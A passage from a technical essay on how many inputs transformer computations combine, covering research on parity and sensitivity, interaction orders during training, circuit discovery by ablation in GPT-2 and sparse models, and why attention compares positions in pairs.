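Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, have particular trouble with parity when every input matters. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this using average sensitivity. For a function whose inputs and output are each +1 or −1, this is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over all possible input strings. Average sensitivity is n for a parity of n inputs, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function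 that copies the first input. Dividing it by the variance of the output gives the mean dimension.

A transformer combines information from different tokens by taking weighted averages. In a long text, one token normally has little effect on the average, but in a parity any token can reverse the answer. Layer normalization can make up for this by dividing a set of internal numbers by their spread, which makes small differences large when the spread is tiny. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer computing parity needs larger parameters or stronger amplification as the input gets longer.

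The amplification also makes the transformer fragile. Hahn and Rofin show that if the inputs are long enough, a tiny random change to the parameters raises the average squared error on parity to nearly 1 or more. That is about as bad as a network that has learned nothing and always outputs 0, which has an error of 1. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such an isolated solution, and a network that fits short strings almost perfectly will still fail on long ones.

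They tested this with strings of 4 to 30 bits. The effect of small parameter changes increased with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller for majority and for copying the first bit. In another experiment, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 values of a random function of ten bits. The transformers' guesses for the remaining values made the function less sensitive than the original, especially with fewer training examples. So when more than one function fit the data, the transformers learned functions of lower average order. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), which reviews this research, also mentions a 2025 study of functions that aren't binary. According to the review, the study's main result is that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and with solutions that small parameter changes disturb less.

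The theorem restricts interactions among nearly all the tokens in a long text, but implies little about interactions among five or ten. Only sensitivity that grows in proportion to the length of the text causes the problem, and a parity of ten tokens has a sensitivity of ten whether the text has 100 tokens or 100,000. Transformers learn such sparse parities well. They can also learn majority votes and apply them to longer strings, even though about a quarter of the variance of a long majority vote lies above order four. Nor do these results show that transformers cannot compute parity, since researchers have built one by hand that does.

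The result also applies only in the limit of very long inputs, and only to transformers that process each token using both earlier and later ones. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it holds for models like GPT, which use only earlier ones.

### Text with a maximum interaction order

Real text isn't labeled with the interactions it contains, so *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) uses modified copies of a dataset. Each copy approximates the original text using token interactions only up to a certain order.

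Rende and colleagues began with models that fill in a missing token. In an ordinary transformer, the weights for combining tokens depend on the tokens themselves, which makes the order of interactions hard to control, so the researchers used fixed weights and squared the result between layers. Squaring a weighted sum of tokens produces products of pairs, and squaring again produces products of four, so the number of layers sets the highest order.

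To make each copy, the researchers took 620 passages from the test set of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They masked one token at a time, drew a replacement from the limited model, and accepted or rejected it based on the model's score for the new passage. They repeated this for 20 passes through each text. The copy from the two-layer model contains phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball", while the four-layer copy is closer to English.

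They then trained an ordinary four-layer model similar to BERT on the original stories and tested it on the copies throughout training:

| Layers in the model that made the copy | Highest order, counting the predicted token | Highest order among the other tokens | When BERT's error on the copy leveled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | about 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | about 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 33 | 32 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

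The third column subtracts one because Rende and colleagues count the predicted token as part of the interaction, much as Halford counts the outcome in his theory. The column applies to the model's scores before the last step turns them into probabilities.

The same pattern occurred with Wikipedia text and with a two-layer GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token. In a separate test on artificial data with known fourth-order interactions, the error plateaued at the levels of the best second-order and third-order approximations. The last layer changed before the earlier layers.

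This is good evidence that a language model goes on to learn structure that a simpler model of the text leaves out, but weaker evidence about its exact order. The six-layer model has more parameters than the four-layer one as well as a higher maximum order, so the higher order may not be why its copy is better. A maximum of 32 also doesn't mean that any interaction among 32 tokens is strong. No copy had a maximum of four, the rough human limit, so the experiment can't show when the model passed it. Each copy began as a real passage, and Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may leave unwanted correlations in the copies.

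### Two phases in the training of classifiers

Quanshi Zhang's group has tracked interactions during training with its usual method, which uses ten players and separates AND interactions from OR interactions. In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained image networks, two small BERT models and a network for three-dimensional shapes, each for 512 passes through its data.

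Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders. In the first phase of training, medium-order and high-order interactions faded and low-order ones grew, until most networks had little else. In the second phase, interactions of higher and higher orders appeared. At about the same time, a growing gap opened between the error on new examples and the lower error on training examples, the usual sign of overfitting.

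The number of possible groups at each order can explain the medium-order interactions in an untrained network. Ten players form 10 groups of one, 252 groups of five and a single group of ten. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues prove that if every interaction is random and has the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of groups, so it peaks at five. If the outputs were random and independent instead, the dividends would grow with order and the peak would move to six. In either case, no interaction needs to be related to the task.

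Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, give a mathematical account of what happens next. They treat training as fitting the final network's interactions while random noise in the parameters gradually decreases. At each stage, the interactions w(T) are those that minimize

average squared error over all maskings + σ² Σ 2^|T| w(T)²

where |T| is the number of players in the group and σ² is the noise level. The second part is a penalty that doubles with each added player, so it is 16 times as heavy for a group of five as for a single player of equal strength. When σ² is large, only low-order interactions are worth their penalty. As σ² falls, higher orders appear, and at zero the result is the final network.

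The curves from this formula closely match those of real networks. However, Qihan Ren and colleagues take the final interactions from the trained network, so the model has the correct end point built in, and they choose σ² at each stage to give the best match. The penalty also increases with order, which favors low orders from the start. The match shows that falling noise describes training well, but other processes that hold back high orders could produce similar curves.

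Two details of the measurements may also make the phases look sharper than they are. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues place the boundary between the phases where the gap in error begins to widen, so the boundary lines up with the gap by definition. Their empirical finding is that interactions were mostly of low order just before that point. Qihan Ren and colleagues count an interaction only if it exceeds 3 percent of the average change in output between masking everything and masking nothing. As this change grows during training, a medium-order interaction can fall below the threshold and disappear from the graph without getting weaker.

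### Decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions

In a 2025 follow-up, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate interactions that generalize to new examples from those that don't. They propose that interactions that generalize have a decay-shaped distribution, with the most strength at order one and less at each higher order, and that those that don't have a spindle-shaped distribution, which peaks at medium orders.

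Networks had roughly decay-shaped distributions at the end of the first phase, and the interactions they gained during overfitting followed a spindle-shaped distribution. Cheng and colleagues then added random noise to the parameters of well-trained networks and, in a separate test, altered input images to mislead the network. Both methods produced spindle-shaped changes, which grew as the noise or alterations became stronger. The researchers could reproduce the distributions of real networks with small errors by fitting a mixture of the two shapes with four adjustable numbers.

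This shows that random damage produces spindles, as one would expect from counting the groups. But a spindle need not come from noise or overfitting. The rule "at least two of these ten patches are visible" could apply to new images as well as to old ones, and it also forms a spindle, with dividends whose total size is 45 at order two, 1,050 at order six and 9 at order ten. OR patterns alone can describe the rule in eleven terms, but those terms have orders nine and ten. Cheng and colleagues caution that the shapes describe a general trend, and that an individual interaction in a spindle may generalize while one in a decay-shaped distribution may not.

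### Does a high order mean overfitting?

The most convincing evidence for a link comes from deliberately mislabeled images. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17 percent of the training images and let the networks memorize them. The networks used interactions of much higher order for these images than for correctly labeled ones. This makes sense, because to classify one 7 as a 2 while still recognizing other 7s, a network must respond to a combination of details that only this image has, and a combination of many details is more likely to be unique.

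They also compared average interactions in training images with those in test images of the same class, and found less overlap at higher orders. Some of this decline could come from measurement error, which grows with order. Comparing two halves of the training set would show how much. The twin-peaks result from Demyanenko and colleagues also supports the link, since the mean dimension was highest in networks that could only just fit their training data.

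Memorization causes high-order interactions, but some may have other causes. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on test data kept improving during the second phase, so the networks were learning something useful along with the overfitted details. In the experiment by Rende and colleagues, the copies came from passages that the model had not trained on. Its error on the six-layer copy was still falling at the end of training, so what it learned late in training helped with new text.

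The amount of data probably determines which of these effects is larger. A particular combination of ten yes-or-no details, each present half the time, occurs in about one example in a thousand. In a thousand training examples it may appear only once, which isn't enough to distinguish a rule from a coincidence. In a million, it appears about a thousand times. More data should therefore weaken accidental high-order interactions and make real ones easier to learn. The number of real ones depends on the task. Deciding whether a film review is positive may need few, while predicting the missing words of a story may need more.

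### Larger models

The available evidence on model size concerns n-gram length, which is related to interaction order. An n-gram is a run of n words, and its statistics give the probability of a word from the n − 1 words before it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with those of n-grams of different lengths. During training, the larger models' predictions come to resemble those of longer n-grams more and those of shorter ones less. Smaller models' predictions end up almost as close to those of the longer n-grams, but stay closer to those of the shorter ones than the larger models' do.

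Larger models therefore use more context, but this doesn't show that more words interact. A model could add up a separate effect for each earlier word and still predict better from four words than from one. Even if a model matched 5-grams perfectly through an interaction among all four preceding words, that interaction would only be of order four. To show that high-order interactions become more important in larger models, someone would have to measure the share of variance above order four in models of several sizes.

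If the conjecture about leaps holds for language models, scale alone adds isolated high-order interactions slowly. With 1,000 relevant inputs to search, training for a thousand times as many steps increases the largest learnable leap by only one variable. Larger models would therefore learn high-order interactions mainly through staircases, in which smaller groups of variables also matter. That would make the interactions easier for methods such as ProxySPEX to find, but not necessarily easier for people to understand.

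### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer can also avoid the difficulty with sensitive functions by writing out intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin trained one to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new output depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the string. Even with about 300 bits, small changes to the parameters had little effect. Hahn and Rofin also prove that the same holds for any procedure that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a fixed number of possible states.

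The final answer still depends on all 300 bits jointly, so the interaction between the input and that answer has order 300, although each written step has order two. Masking the prompt and measuring only the answer could therefore make the reasoning of a model that reasons in writing look much harder to follow than it is.

During training, though, Hahn and Rofin supplied the correct intermediate results x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, which are the terms of a staircase. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn steps that somebody else has found. They did not test whether a model could discover useful steps itself, as it would have to if it were trained only on final answers.

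## How many internal components produce a behavior

A transformer that writes out intermediate results leaves a record that people can read, but it does most of its computing in internal components such as attention heads and neurons. To find which components produce a behavior, researchers remove some and check whether the behavior remains. The components they are left with form a circuit. Some of the best-studied circuits have between ten and thirty parts. That is far more than the three or four variables people can relate at once, but the parts of a circuit don't have to interact.

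### Finding and testing a circuit

A researcher first chooses a behavior and a number that measures it. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". A suitable measure is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The researcher then removes (ablates) components one at a time and ranks them by how much the measure changes.

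Ablation needs a replacement value, just as masking does. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can give later layers a signal they never receive in normal use. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that using the component's average output instead reduces this risk. Researchers can also copy in the component's output from a similar prompt with a different answer, but this reveals only components that respond differently to the two prompts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give the example of a model that must track whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts use the same variable name, so copying between them misses the parts of the model that track the name, even though the task requires them.

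Researchers can test a candidate circuit in several ways. They test faithfulness, or sufficiency, by keeping only the circuit and checking whether the behavior remains, and necessity by removing only the circuit and checking whether the behavior disappears. One way to test completeness, or whether the circuit leaves anything out, is to remove the same few components from the circuit and from the whole model. If the whole model then performs the behavior much better than the circuit does, it must contain substitutes for those components that the circuit lacks.

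### The circuit for naming the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced how the small version of GPT-2 picks "Mary" as the next word after a prompt that names Mary once and John twice, and tested the circuit for faithfulness and completeness. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others stop later heads from attending to it, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated the other heads, the circuit kept about 87 percent of the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

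When the researchers removed all three name movers, the difference fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backup heads and two heads that lower the score of the correct name.

A person can follow this circuit without relating all 26 variables at once, because it works in stages and the heads within a stage mostly do similar jobs. The count omits the model's MLP blocks, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which the researchers left running.

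### Same size, different joint dependence

Twenty components can each contribute independently, pass a signal along a chain, substitute for one another, or all be needed for a single later step. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove components together as well as separately. The table shows invented scores for two components, A and B. In the last column, the experimenter removes A but holds B at the output it has when A is working.

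| Arrangement | Both working | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A removed, B held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 5 points | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A passes a signal to B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A later step requires both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always run, and either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B starts only when A fails | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction, calculated from the first four columns of scores by the usual subtraction, is 0 for the additive pair, +10 for the next two arrangements, and −10 for the last two. Its sign distinguishes redundant components from those that depend on each other, but it doesn't distinguish a chain from a step that combines two signals. The last column distinguishes those two. In a chain, B's usual output is enough to restore the behavior because A matters only through B.

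A chain of twenty components is much easier to follow than a single step that needs twenty signals at once, because a person can take the chain one link at a time, and each link relates only an input to an output. But ablation gives a single dividend of order twenty in both cases, since removing any link of the chain also destroys the behavior.

Single ablations also miss redundancy. If twenty components contribute equally and independently, removing any one reduces the behavior by 5 percent, and the losses add up to 100 percent. If all twenty are essential, removing any one eliminates the behavior, and the losses add up to 2,000 percent. If any one of them is enough, removing as many as nineteen has no effect, so even testing all 190 pairs wouldn't reveal the redundancy.

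Kadem and Zheng point out that a widely used definition of faithfulness assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. They say this assumption often fails in transformers, partly because later components compensate for missing ones. They also describe a 2019 experiment in which removing most of BERT's 144 heads one at a time had little effect, though this doesn't show that the model could work without all of those heads at once.

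### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues removed many attention heads at once, which can reveal redundancy. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on high-school history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32 separately, treating the 96 heads in each group as the players. They removed a head by setting its output to zero, and the value function was the model's accuracy on a training set of questions.

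A ProxySPEX analysis divided the variation in accuracy among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a markedly larger share in deeper layers. The number of head pairs can't explain the increase, because every group of layers has 1,488 pairs within layers and 3,072 across them.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they can't form a chain. The layer adds their outputs, and any interaction has to arise afterwards. After layer 32, little remains except an MLP block, a rescaling step and the choice of the highest-scoring answer. Because of that last step, a head that raises the correct answer's score changes accuracy only when it changes whether that answer scores highest. Some of the interaction in the deepest layers may therefore come from measuring accuracy instead of the correct answer's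 score. The three shares also don't show how many heads interact at once, or whether they are redundant or depend on each other.

The interactions help predict which heads the model can do without. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove, then tested the model on new questions. At three levels of pruning in each group of layers, the model was more accurate than when they chose heads with an additive fit or took the best of 5,000 random selections. This may be because some heads are redundant. An additive fit gives two interchangeable heads the same score, so it tends to keep both or remove both, when the best choice is to keep one.

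The experiment covers one model and one school subject, and it randomly switches off about half of the 96 heads at a time. Heads that can replace each other when so many are off may do different things in the intact model.

### Networks trained with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every neuron connects to every channel it could read from or write to, so a circuit for even a simple behavior can involve many parts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

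They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the stream of information between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

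The researchers also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each:

| Task | Size of the circuit | Edges between its main components and the network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Close a flat or a nested list | 7 nodes, 4 edges in a simplified version | 283 |
| Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

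The string circuit has two steps. First, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

Fan-in, the number of components that feed directly into one component, is a better measure than circuit size of what a person has to hold in mind. Gao and colleagues count the edges in each circuit, which gives only the average fan-in. The string circuit has 0.75 edges per node and the list circuit has 0.57, so a typical node receives at most one or two. These averages leave out some places where signals meet. For example, the attention head combines where to look with what to copy, but no edge represents that combination.

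The last column of the table, however, shows that the four main components of the string circuit have about ten connections each, counting both directions, and those of the list circuit have 47. To understand everything such a component does, and not only its part in one task, a person would often have to consider more than four inputs.

The list circuit also shows that a small circuit can produce high-order interactions among its inputs. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This procedure can be described in one sentence, but it resembles a majority vote, in which the effect of each token can depend on many others.

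The explanation of the list circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model averages over the text, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to mistake a nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake.

### When a small circuit is enough but not essential

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any one token.

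The researchers took one prompt from earlier work on these stories and added 15 in the same style. The model assigned a high probability to its answer for all 16. For each prompt, they searched for a set of neurons, or circuit, that could reproduce the prediction with all other neurons set to zero. They counted a circuit as sufficient if the correct word kept at least 95 percent of its original probability. They found sufficient circuits of at most 50 neurons for 15 prompts, and the median circuit had 12. Twenty neurons were enough for 14 of the 16 prompts.

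Removing the same 20 neurons from the full model was less decisive. In 11 cases it cut the word's probability to a fifth or less, but in the other five much more remained. The two tests can give very different sizes for the same prediction:

| Predicted word | Neurons that are enough to reproduce it | Neurons to remove to cut its probability to a fifth | Share of probability left after removing 20 |
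|---|---|---|---|
| "cry" | 15 | 3 | 1% |
| "table" | 19 | 4 | 1% |
| "eat" | 11 | 11 | 14% |
| "read" | 10 | more than 50 | 38% |
| "mirror" | 3 | more than 50 | 63% |

Predicting "cry" takes 15 neurons, but removing three is enough to prevent it. We would expect this if the neurons form a chain or if a later step needs several of them. Given "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves about 90 percent of its probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways.

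Probabilities make the redundancy look greater than it is, because they change little near 100 percent. The model originally gave "mirror" a probability of 99.9 percent. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), this is 6.9, and removing the three neurons lowers it sharply, to 2.2. The three neurons alone give 3.2. If the effects of these neurons and the rest of the network simply added up on this scale, a model with no active neurons would have to give "mirror" a probability of roughly 10 to 25 percent. That seems too high, so some of the redundancy is probably real.

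The circuits are small partly because of the model's design. With five layers and eight active neurons in each, at most 40 neurons can be active at any token, although neurons at earlier tokens also matter. The counts also exclude the attention heads, which remain active throughout.

Even so, circuits this small allow a more direct test of joint dependence. With 12 neurons, researchers could run all 4,096 combinations of kept and removed neurons and calculate every dividend, as Quanshi Zhang's group does for ten words. They could then hold some neurons at their usual outputs, as in the last column of the table for A and B, to distinguish chains from steps that combine many signals.

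The same study shows how much the size of a circuit depends on which units are counted. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the activity associated with one sparse neuron, while each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. Although the two layers compute nearly the same function, a circuit that uses one neuron in the sparse layer could involve about 20 in the dense one.

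### Sparse units from ordinary models

Finding small circuits in models that people already use would be more useful. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense matrix of weights with the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. Each unit between the two matrices reads from relatively few inputs and writes to relatively few outputs, so researchers can remove it as they would a neuron.

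They applied this to one matrix at a time in GPT-2 and several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on tasks that included naming the indirect object. At equal levels of sufficiency and necessity, their circuits had fewer edges than those from methods that train a substitute for part of the model. They compared circuits only when the replacements had almost the same effect on the model's ability to predict text. Exact splits into dense matrices led to circuits with more edges, so splitting the matrix does not by itself explain the advantage.

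We can learn little from these single-matrix results about how many components produce a behavior, because a circuit here is only the part of one matrix that the task relies on, and the rest of the model keeps working normally. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the small GPT-2, then adjusted the remaining weights to restore the model's performance. They compared the result with a model they trained from the start with sparse weights, using Gao and colleagues' method without its limit on active neurons.

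The two models predicted text about equally well and had circuits of broadly similar size on two of the four tasks. On the other two, one of which was naming the indirect object, the circuits of the model trained from the start failed the necessity test, because removing them barely reduced performance or even improved it. This suggests that training with sparse weights doesn't guarantee that pruning will find the parts a model relies on. Yan and colleagues also caution that the units in their method aren't always independent.

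### Does each task have its own circuit?

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, most of its components should recur across prompts, and they should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both predictions in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic, naming the indirect object and science questions.

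They ranked components by their estimated effect on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10 percent. The estimate multiplies the difference in a component's output between two contrasting prompts by the gradient of the answer's score, which avoids a separate run for each component. A task's circuit consisted of the components that made the top 10 percent for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual neurons, using two ways of estimating effects:

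| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% or 78% | 4% or 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 29 or 27 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific. Removing the circuit for one task usually damaged another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit, because the circuits share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts. In one model, Li and Subramani also tried sparse features, which are learned patterns of activity meant to be easier to interpret than neurons, and got similar results.

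An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so a circuit made of whole blocks can have few parts without showing most of what distinguishes one task from another. Circuits for single prompts contain tens of thousands of neurons, and roughly a thousand neurons recur across a task. Neither count measures how many variables a person would have to relate to one another to follow the computation.

The choice of method had a surprisingly large effect. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task scored 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average. Redundancy could explain part of the disagreement, since the methods may pick different members of a group that can replace one another, but estimation error could too.

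Li and Subramani suggest that shared components may be useful to many tasks rather than a flaw in the method. They also ask whether a circuit should be a looser set of components that varies from prompt to prompt. The circuit for naming the indirect object has some of this flexibility, because its backup heads take over when the usual ones fail.

### How far the sizes depend on the method

A circuit's size is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold that produced it. Li and Subramani set the size of each prompt's circuit in advance, so that size isn't a finding about the model. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, 20 neurons gave the word "door" 91 percent of its original probability, but it took 49 to reach 95 percent. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 91 percent would therefore have more than halved the size of that circuit.

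Gao and colleagues also used a threshold, which typically corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86 percent. They compared sparse and dense models at many thresholds, and the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller at each one, so the ratio is more reliable than any particular count. When they removed the circuits from otherwise intact models, performance fell sharply.

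Manual simplification can reduce the component count further, as it did for the list circuit. The researchers checked that another attention layer did almost the same job as the one in the circuit, then removed it and strengthened the remaining one to compensate. The simplified circuit is a fair description of the algorithm, but it does not include every component that carries it out.

Fixing the other nodes at their averages could also make a circuit look cleaner than it is, because a node that the pruning discards may vary in ways that interfere with the task. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural values should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from randomly chosen text. I find their reply reasonable for the claim that the circuits help perform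 the task, but it doesn't show that nothing else in the network performs the same function.

The unusual architecture is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to ordinary models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable ones. To connect the two kinds of model, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest the dense model has similar signals, though they don't show that its circuits are as small.

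The tasks are also very simple. Each has two possible answers, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those looked simple. They expect circuits for complex behaviors in more capable models to be "extremely large and complicated" even if the method works well, and they allow that such behaviors may have no simple description. We would expect a small circuit for a task that depends on one quotation mark, whether or not models routinely combine many variables in other tasks.

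## How many items a single network operation relates

Take ten bits, each 0 or 1, and ask whether the number of 1s is odd. Like the lamp with eight switches, this is a single interaction among all the inputs, here of order ten. Yet a computer can find it in nine steps that each combine only two things. The step is XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose the bits are

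1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

The first step combines 1 and 0 into 1, the next combines that 1 with the third bit into 0, and so on along the row. The nine results are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The final 0 means that the number of 1s is even, and the row does contain six.

Each step has an interaction order of only two, and the steps don't all have to happen one after another. A computer could combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. This still takes nine steps but only four rounds.

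Two-input steps can compute any function of bits, so finding that a computation uses small steps means little by itself. Functions differ in how many steps they need. Most functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n steps, according to a counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon. That is about 100 steps for ten bits and 36 million for thirty, but the parity of thirty bits needs only 29. A short sequence of steps helps a network only if the network finds it, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists parity among the known weaknesses of transformers.

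### Order depends on the units

The first bit and the results of the nine steps make ten running tallies. They contain the same information as the bits, since each bit after the first is the XOR of two neighboring tallies. If the bits are independent coin tosses, so are the tallies. We could therefore also treat the tallies as the inputs. The parity of all ten bits would then have order one, because it is the last tally. The third bit would have order two instead of one.

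Any function has order one if we treat its output as the input unit. For example, a network might diagnose a disease from forty test results through a very complicated interaction. If we call its diagnosis y and treat y as the input, the output equals y and so has order one. This is true but useless, because y contains the whole computation we wanted to understand.

An interaction order is therefore always relative to a list of units, and a person who is free to choose the units can make it as low as they like. The tally is a better unit than y because it leaves less computation unexplained. Each tally takes one XOR to compute, so a reader can break the tallies down into small steps, whereas breaking down y means starting the original problem from the beginning.

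A legitimate unit also has to exist in the network. A person might follow a parity by tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, while the network adds up all the 1s and then checks whether the total is odd. To show that the network uses the running odd-or-even tally, an experimenter would have to find it in the network's activity, reverse it partway through, and see the answer reverse.

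Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give conditions of this kind for splitting a network's parameters into parts. The parts have to add up to the original parameters. As few as possible should matter for any one input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output the same. Each part should also be as simple as possible. A single part containing the entire network would meet every condition except simplicity, so simplicity is the condition that rules out units like y.

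Their method also passes a test of whether its parts are arbitrary. They ran it at four capacities, the largest allowing eight times as many parts as the smallest, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate a layer with learned features, used nearly all the features they were allowed, so their count depended mostly on the researcher's setting. The steady count suggests that the parts are probably not just an artifact of the method, though it doesn't prove that they are the right ones.

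None of these conditions requires that a person recognize what a unit represents.

### What attention compares

In a transformer, the natural units are the positions in the text. An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position, called a query, a key and a value. The score between position i and position j is the dot product of one query and one key:

score(i,j) = Σ qᵢ(l) · kⱼ(l) / √d, summed over the d entries of the lists

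No third position enters into this score. The softmax step then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i,j) = exp(score(i,j)) / Σ exp(score(i,k)), summed over every position k that i can attend to

The head's output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The denominator makes every weight depend on every score. Suppose position A has an exponentiated score of 4, and positions B and C can each have 1 or 4. A's weight is 4/6 when both have 1, 4/9 when one of them has 4, and 4/12 when both do. The usual subtraction gives 4/12 − 4/9 − 4/9 + 4/6 = 1/9, so B and C interact in their effect on A's weight, although no score compares them. With a thousand positions, all thousand interact. The interaction is still easy to follow, because the other positions affect A's weight only through their total.

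After the attention step, an MLP block processes each position separately. In the next layer, attention again compares two positions at a time, but each may now contain information from many earlier words. If each depends on a hundred words, the attention score for the pair can depend on two hundred. The score's order is two if we count the layer's inputs, but may be in the hundreds if we count words.

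When researchers describe attention as pairwise, they mean that it relates two positions, not two numbers. Each position in the small GPT-2 holds 768 numbers, and a neuron in the MLP block can take all of them as input.

### Matching pairs and matching triples

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, used two tasks to show the effects of comparing positions in pairs. In both tasks, the input is a list of N whole numbers. The network must mark every number that adds up to a multiple of a fixed number M when combined with one other number in the list (the pair task) or with two others (the triple task). If M is 100 and the list is 30, 70, 25, 45 and 12, the network should mark 30 and 70 in the pair task, and 30, 25 and 45 in the triple task.

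A single attention head can do the pair task. Place each number x on a circle at an angle of 360° · x/M. The cosine of the sum of two angles is 1 when the numbers add up to a multiple of M and lower otherwise. Since

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

the query (cos a, −sin a) and the key (cos b, sin b) have exactly this dot product. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes softmax put nearly all the weight on perfect matches. An extra blank entry, which always scores as high as a perfect match, takes the weight when there isn't one.

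The same trick fails for triples, because the cosine of three added angles contains products of three numbers, one from each member of the triple. A score computed from only 30 and 25 can't depend on whether 45 is also in the list. The head then blends the whole list into one weighted average, which is too small to store every sum of two numbers in the list.

Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot do the triple task unless its number of heads or the length of its queries and keys grows as a power of N. They also prove that a transformer can do it efficiently when the numbers in a triple are always close together, or when the input contains suitable hints. For transformers with many layers and no hints, they conjecture that the width, depth, embedding size or numerical precision must still grow as a power of N, and they support this with a heuristic argument.

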